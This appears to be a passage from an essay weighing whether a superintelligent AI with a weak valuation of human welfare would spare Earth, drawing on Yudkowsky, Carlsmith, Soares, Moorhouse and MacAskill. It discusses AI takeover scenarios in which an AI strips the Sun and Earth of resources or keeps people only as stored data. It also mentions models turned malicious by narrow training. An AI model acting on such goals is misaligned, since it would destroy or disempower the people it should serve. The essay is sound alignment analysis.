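That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't hand $77 to anyone who asks. An agent with no interest in some purpose won't spend even a tiny fraction of its resources on it. If Arnault did spend $77 on something, it would be almost entirely because he wanted to, rather than because he is rich.

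People couldn't buy the light either. Under the law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at producing everything still gains by trading with a weaker one, but the law assumes that both countries will go on existing. It doesn't imply that people could produce more from Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still work after people had cars, and many were slaughtered anyway.

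Yudkowsky thinks that if training produces a strange utility function with a hundred terms, at least one will probably be of a kind that the AI can always satisfy slightly better with slightly more energy. Such an AI would have a reason to collect all the light it could, while a more easily satisfied one might leave some uncollected. This complicates the hope that an AI with many goals would have a good one, because each extra term also raises the chance of an insatiable one. If each term had only a 1 in 20 chance of being insatiable, an AI with 200 independent terms would almost certainly have at least one that was.

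Commenters on Yudkowsky's thread replied that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for people in need would have been right. They also thought the comparison used the wrong request, because people would be asking the AI to let them keep what they already have. The AI would have to spare only one Earth, whereas Arnault can't give $77 to everybody. One commenter thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He said that Arnault may have done some good, but that a powerful mind wouldn't give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it didn't have.

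He is right about an AI that has no term for people. But if an AI has such a term, even a weak one could be enough, because Earth needs so little of the Sun's light. The AI should leave the hole if it values the survival of everyone on Earth more than it values one two-billionth of what it could otherwise do with the Sun's light. But, like kindness in Christiano's sense, the term has to concern people who already exist.

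Sunlight may also be the smallest part of what an AI would give up by sparing Earth. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that needed rock and metal quickly would lose a lot by leaving it intact. One commenter distinguished caring a little from caring enough, since an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival still wouldn't pay for a sealed habitat after it had taken the planet apart. An AI could also use fewer resources by storing information about people instead of keeping them alive. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the post's author granted that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could keep only genetic data and the contents of the internet and restart humanity later, which would kill everyone now alive.

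The post nevertheless predicts that even a slight concern for humanity would let people live very well, on a tiny, fixed share of the universe. A superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to mistreat them, whereas farmers save money by crowding their animals. A commenter called this balance very fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would share power. The margin seems wider than that, because an AI could keep people alive with half a billionth of the Sun's output or with 1% of it, which is more than 20 million times as much.

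### The zoo, the spruce trees and the smallest happy mind

In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky challenged Patel to name a utility function that a flourishing humanity would best satisfy. Patel suggested that an AI might keep people like animals in a zoo. When Yudkowsky said this didn't sound like flourishing, Patel said "zoo" was the wrong word. Yudkowsky replied that it was the wrong word because Patel didn't want a zoo, and asked why a zoo wasn't a good prediction.

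Patel then pointed out that spruce trees are still plentiful hundreds of thousands of years after humans became intelligent, though someone watching at the time might have asked whether spruces could survive alongside such a creature. Yudkowsky answered that in the long run spruces would survive only if some people specifically wanted them to. He also asked what Patel hoped to preserve, including whether the trees would still have diseases and whether those diseases would be kept alive too. He said an AI with a similar fondness for people might keep them in their ancestral state, still dying of cancer and old age, or make them relive one day forever. It might prefer the humans of 50,000 years ago because they were more quaint, or be just as satisfied with bacteria, which are as old-fashioned and far more numerous. Patel conceded that Yudkowsky had the better argument.

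Yudkowsky's questions are a good test for any motive someone invented because it would be nice for humans. The trees still show that a dominant species can leave a weaker one alone without caring much about it, but humans have never been able to use all the land and light on Earth, and a superintelligence might be able to. Unlike a spruce, a person in the AI's zoo would have an opinion about how they were kept, and might reasonably prefer the zoo to extinction. One commenter on the sunlight thread argued that it is better to be a happy pet than to be dead, and that many people already depend on others and have lives worth living.

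Like the machine that Muehlhauser and Helm described, an AI with a term for pleasure could fill the galaxies with the smallest possible happy minds, simply because that would be an efficient use of resources. A human body uses about 100 watts. If the smallest mind capable of pleasure needed a thousandth of a watt, the energy for one person could run 100,000 of them. Giving these minds anything that pleasure didn't require, such as a memory or a friend, would reduce the number the AI could run.

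In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say such a future would likely be an "incomprehensible tragedy" compared with the varied, happy one that people might have had. It doesn't follow that an empty universe would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who call such beings "happiness machines", point out that whether this future is a tragedy depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing also requires things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, a future of happiness machines loses almost everything. But if only experiences matter, using the same galaxies for rich human lives would be the tragedy.

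### A term with the wrong sign

A weight can also be negative. An AI with a negative weight on conscious experience would want as little of it as possible, so it would keep its galaxies empty of conscious life. An AI that wanted intense feeling of any kind, or one that counted distress in an outcome's favour, would be worse. A network that valued dramatic human stories might end up with something like this, since most stories involve somebody in trouble.

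Under logarithmic returns, a term for suffering would get its five million galaxies just as a term for happiness would. One commenter on the sunlight thread objected that people who say AIs might care slightly about humans and keep them alive hardly mention outcomes worse than death. The complaint is fair because both possibilities depend on the AI taking an interest in minds. An AI that wanted only tiles would have little reason to create anyone who could suffer.

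A term about feelings can be bad news on average even if it is more likely to favour happiness than suffering. Suppose that a galaxy of suffering is k times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good, and that the term would get the same share of the galaxies whichever it favoured. The term is then good news on average only if it is more than k times as likely to favour happiness as suffering. MacAskill tentatively gives bad things like suffering between 4 and 10 times the weight of good ones. The chance that the term favours happiness would then have to be above 80% for a weight of 4, or above about 91% for a weight of 10.

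No experiment has measured how often training would reverse the sign of a goal. Developers train models to be considerate, which should help, and in the tests with imaginary sponsors, models did worse work for harmful causes. But narrow training on insecure code made models malicious towards people rather than just indifferent, so a network can evidently keep its concepts of human welfare and start to act against it.

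### Carlsmith on fragile values and other people

Yudkowsky expects near misses to be almost worthless too. He has written that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI created from it would drop rapidly. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why this should be a problem only for AIs, since humans also differ in what they value.

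The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for fragility concerns extremal Goodhart. Two scoring rules can be closely correlated across ordinary outcomes but uncorrelated among the extreme outcomes that a very powerful optimiser can reach. Suppose that two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.9. The best of a billion outcomes by the first score will be about six standard deviations above average. If the correlation holds even for extreme outcomes, that outcome will be about 5.4 standard deviations above average by the second score, which is very good. If the correlation disappears at the extremes, it will typically be no better than average by the second score. Fragility therefore depends on when and why the correlation breaks down, and Carlsmith says that its defenders need to say a lot more about this.

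The argument applies to any two agents whose values differ at all. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future in which everyone repeats one perfect experience or lives inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky counts both among the futures that have lost nearly all value. Two utilitarians who agree about almost everything today might eventually settle on slightly different definitions of pleasure, and each would then regard the other's universe as a waste. People who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would trust only themselves, and only as they are now, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, and Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer.

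One could reply that people have similar brains and cultures, and would come to agree if they thought long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended yet. If it is false and small differences in values ruin a future, most futures run by other humans are nearly worthless too. If people's differences are tolerable, small errors in an AI's values might be tolerable as well. A pessimist can still say that an AI's values would differ from ours by much more than people's values differ from each other. That is plausible, but the general argument for fragility doesn't establish how far off training would leave an AI's values.

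In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith turns from agents' tastes to whether they respect other people's boundaries. He imagines a group of people who are kind and scrupulously law-abiding but spend their money on filling their gardens and garages with paperclips. Liberal societies don't object to such people, just as they don't object to stamp collectors. He then supposes that the group fairly gains so much wealth and power that most of the galaxies will become paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure and very generous territory. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

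If he is right, people who hope for one good term would do better to hope for respect for boundaries than for a love of fun. A term for fun would only compete with the other 199 for galaxies, while respect for boundaries would restrict how the AI pursued all its other goals. If that respect were just one more term in a weighted sum, though, the AI would cross a boundary whenever it gained enough on the other terms. It would protect people reliably only if it had a very large weight or worked as a rule that no gain could override.

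### How narrow the target is

People alive today might ask for nothing more than a secure territory. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a much more demanding standard. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even gamble between the two. They call anything above that "mostly-great" and argue that few futures qualify, including many that would seem wonderful to us.

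In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. One factor near 0 is enough to make the product small. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of about 0.02. With five factors, the expected value of the future is 1/32, and even a future that is better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. If an AI has one good term that raises one of the five factors to 1 and leaves the other four random, the expected value only doubles, to 1/16. This is a toy model, and if the factors were averaged instead, one perfect factor would guarantee a value of at least 0.2. But the model expresses the fragility of value quite exactly, and on that view one good term achieves very little.

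If value is proportional to resources, a perfect society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, because there are 20 billion galaxies to fill. An AI that devoted 0.5% of its galaxies to exactly the right thing would achieve 0.005 of that future's value. MacAskill expects a future in which humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover to achieve less than 0.1, so on his estimate the AI would achieve at least a twentieth as much as people would.

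Someone who thinks value levels off might consider 0.5% of the galaxies nearly as good as all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this view can also be demanding. The most natural version adds up good and bad things separately, so the value of the good things approaches a ceiling while the bad things keep adding up. If one good society around one star is enough for a mostly-great future, one star system's worth of bad things is enough to prevent it, and there are about 10²² stars within reach. An AI would have to avoid almost all suffering in the 99.5% of its territory it used for its other 199 terms, even if only one term gave it a reason to.

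Their conclusion is hard to accept in full. It implies that a 60% chance of a near-best future, with a 40% chance of extinction, is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that people would find marvellous. They acknowledge that this isn't intuitively obvious. People who would prefer the guarantee can reasonably use a lower standard, by which one well-aimed term with a modest share of the galaxies could be enough.

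### What reflection could do to a weak term

These calculations treat the AI's weights and curves as settled. Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of interconnected parts without a distinct goal, and expects their eventual behavior to depend on how they resolve the tensions between those parts. In this process an AI would settle both its weights and the shape of its returns curves, and for a weak term the shape could matter more than the weight.

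The need to be efficient wouldn't settle the question, because an AI can be consistent with either diminishing or linear returns. The rate at which it trades tiles against flourishing can change as it gets more of either. The outcome might depend on how the AI becomes consistent. Suppose that its 200 drives in effect bargain with each other, that each favours having as many galaxies as possible, and that none gets anything without an agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains, which would give each drive 0.5% of the galaxies. If the AI instead adopted whatever plan most of its drives favoured, the other 199 could outvote the one for flourishing.

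Reflection sometimes favours a weak drive, as in Soares's example of sneering at a rival group. But an AI could decide that its liking for flourishing was only a confused form of a stronger liking, perhaps for grateful messages, and merge the two.

In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't expect such mistakes to correct themselves. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, so experience can correct them. Experience doesn't correct a utility function in this way, and a mind could settle on and consistently endorse many different sets of goals. Carlsmith answers that human minds are also a mess of parts, and that experience doesn't correct their final values either. People do at least begin with a strong interest in how human lives go. An AI with one weak term for flourishing could drop it and still predict the world perfectly, and nothing it observed afterwards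 would give it a reason to restore the term.
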